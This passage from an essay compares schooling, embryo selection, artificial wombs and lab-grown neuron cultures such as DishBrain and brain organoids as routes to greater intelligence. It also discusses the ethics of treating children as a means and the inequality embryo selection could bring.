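The first two come from natural experiments. School entry depends on date of birth, so two children of nearly the same age may differ by a full year of school. Governments have also raised the leaving age. Norway increased compulsory schooling from seven to nine years between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different places. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports an estimated gain of 3.7 points per year of school, based on over 100,000 Norwegian men who took a test at 19, before military service.

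The figure for higher education is less reliable because people choose whether to go to university. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing people with the same earlier IQ score. But the earlier test was imprecise, so those who went to university were probably slightly more able than their scores suggested, and some of the apparent gain was ability they already had.

It's also unclear whether the added points reflect greater general ability. Ritchie and colleagues followed about a thousand Scots who had taken a test at 11 and took more around the age of 70. The results best fit the explanation that education had improved particular skills rather than a general ability behind all of them. This may not matter much to an employer, since a nurse, for example, uses particular skills. We also can't multiply five points by twelve years of school, because the studies measure the effect of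 one extra year and don't show that the gains keep adding up.

Even so, schooling compares well with embryo selection. A year of American public school costs roughly $17,000, and IVF costs about $15,000 before embryo scoring. The two offer a similar number of IQ points for similar money, and the evidence for schooling comes from people who have received it. But each year of school also takes a year of the pupil's life. The main way to save time is to let quick pupils skip grades. They generally do as well as their older classmates, but this saves only a year or two out of twenty.

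### Artificial wombs

In 2017 Emily Partridge, Alan Flake and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive in bags of warm fluid for up to four weeks. The youngest were about as developed as a human fetus at 23 weeks. Tubes joined each lamb's umbilical cord to a device that added oxygen to its blood and removed carbon dioxide. The lamb's own heart pushed the blood through the device, because a pump can overload such a small heart. The lambs opened their eyes and grew wool, and their lungs and brains developed normally as far as the researchers could tell.

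Researchers in Australia and Japan have since supported even smaller lambs for several days. In 2023, advisers to the Food and Drug Administration discussed what a first trial on human babies would need. The aim would be to help babies born at around 22 to 24 weeks, many of whom now die or have lasting disabilities.

These devices take over in the middle of a pregnancy. At the start of development, scientists have grown human embryos in dishes for about two weeks, when law or custom in many countries requires them to stop. Nobody has a way to sustain development outside the body for the roughly five months in between.

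An artificial womb wouldn't shorten pregnancy, because a fetus's own cells largely set the pace of its growth. Even eliminating pregnancy would save less than 4% of the time, since it takes about nine months of a process that lasts nearly 21 years. An artificial womb could allow babies with heads too big to fit through a pelvis, but the brain does most of its growing after birth anyway. It could also allow more births than there are women willing to be pregnant, but adults would still have to raise the children, and children in the Bucharest orphanages developed poorly because too few adults cared for them.

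### Neurons that play Pong

If growing a whole person takes too long, one might try growing only the neurons. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, put about 800,000 neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected them to the video game Pong. Some cultures came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. The system, DishBrain, worked like this:

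1. Eight electrodes stimulated one area of the culture. Which electrode was active, and how fast it pulsed, indicated where the ball was.
2. Activity in two other areas moved the paddle up or down.
3. After a hit, all the electrodes gave a short, regular burst.
4. After a miss, the culture got four seconds of random stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

The feedback was based on the idea that neurons tend to act in ways that make their input more predictable, so a culture should come to avoid misses without any other reward.

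The researchers compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the remaining fifteen. The cultures' rallies got longer on average, while those of three control groups did not. The controls were chips without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a simulated paddle moved by random noise. A second experiment varied the feedback, and only cultures that got the regular and random stimulation improved.

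That is reasonable evidence that something in the cultures adapted to the game, but the effect was small. Late in the session, the human cultures didn't have significantly more long rallies (more than three hits) than the chips without cells. The cultures also didn't improve from day to day over three days of testing.

The word "sentience" in the title drew more criticism than the data. Kagan and colleagues defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which doesn't require feeling anything. In 2023, about thirty researchers replied in the same journal that the experiment was not evidence of sentience or intelligence in the usual sense of either word. They had a point, since most readers will take "sentience" to mean that the dish has experiences.

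Kagan's company, Cortical Labs, claims that its cultures learn efficiently. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, a follow-up from 2025, compared them with artificial networks that learn by trial and error, and the cultures did better when both had about the same amount of practice. The artificial networks started with random parameters and would normally practice far more. With enough practice, such networks play Pong almost perfectly, and no culture has played nearly as well.

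In 2025 Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, for about \$35,000. It is a box that keeps human neurons alive on a chip for up to six months. In early 2026 a programmer got one to play the shooting game Doom, and it played better than chance but far worse than a practised human. A Swiss company, FinalSpark, rents out time on brain organoids, which are small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells.

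An organoid contains several kinds of cell in three dimensions, so it resembles a developing brain more closely than a flat culture does. It usually has no blood supply, so its middle starves once the organoid is more than a few millimetres across. In 2023 a group in Indiana used one to help a computer tell eight speakers apart by their vowels, with 78% accuracy. Early in 2026, researchers in California reported that mouse organoids had learnt to balance a virtual pole. The organoids met the researchers' standard in nearly half of the trials with well-chosen feedback, compared with under 5% with random feedback, but they lost the skill after a 45-minute rest.

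| | DishBrain culture | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | about 800,000 | about 86 billion |
| Input | 8 electrodes | 2 million optic nerve fibres, plus the other senses |
| Experience | sessions of 20 minutes | 16,000 waking hours by age four |
| What it learns | to hit a ball slightly more often | to walk, talk and guess what people want |

The child has over 100,000 times as many neurons as the dish. Adding cells to the dish wouldn't make it match the child's brain, because a fetus makes, moves and connects its neurons in an order that gives the brain a structure a flat culture lacks. Kagan and colleagues suggest that general intelligence from living neurons could in theory arrive before the artificial kind. A culture with the structure of a brain would still need something like a body and a childhood to learn from, and there's no sign that its cells would mature any faster than a child's.

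### Treating children as a means

An engineer can delete a disappointing model, but a girl who turns out worse at maths than her polygenic score predicted still has her own life to live. Most people would say that nobody should have had her for the sake of her maths. The philosopher Immanuel Kant argued more generally that we should never treat a person merely as a means. A government that bred children to staff its hospitals in 2050 would break that rule, particularly if it then stopped them from choosing other careers.

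The word "merely" allows parents some reasons of their own for having a child. People have always had children partly for such reasons, including help on the farm or company in old age, and many of them loved the children anyway. Parents who pick the highest-scoring embryo may love their child too. ASRM worries that parents who have seen a score may later push the child towards what it predicts and close off what she would have preferred. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, objects that screening companies press parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

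Defenders of embryo selection argue that parents have a right to make their own reproductive choices. ASRM agrees that patients' choices deserve respect but thinks that doesn't justify selling a test that nobody has shown to work. This objection would be much weaker if the tests proved accurate, but the worry about pressure would get stronger.

It is hard to say that selection harms the child, though, because it determines which child is born and doesn't change any particular child's intelligence. She can't complain that she would have been better off if her parents had picked another embryo, since she wouldn't have existed. With editing, the embryo would probably have become a child without the edit, so a botched edit leaves somebody worse off, which is a good reason for stricter rules on editing.

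Inequality is a more practical problem. Astral Codex Ten concedes that rich families will get any benefit first, but replies that they already buy tutors and that new technology tends to get cheaper. Reading a genome, for example, cost about \$100 million in 2000 and costs around \$100 now. But the price of IVF, which is also needed, has hardly fallen in 25 years, and the procedure involves weeks of hormones and minor surgery for the woman. Most of the genetic data also comes from people of European descent, and the scores predict less well for everyone else, an inequality that cheaper tests won't remove.

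Growing neurons without a child avoids all this for now, if a culture of 800,000 neurons feels nothing. That is likely, though nobody can prove it, and a honeybee's working brain has only slightly more neurons. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* notes that some organoids produce electrical activity similar to the brain waves doctors record from the scalp. These waves aren't much evidence of experience, since they can arise in tissue that does nothing else a brain does. But tissue that could learn a nurse's job would have to resemble a human brain far more closely than any organoid does now, and its owners would then struggle to justify giving it less protection than a child.
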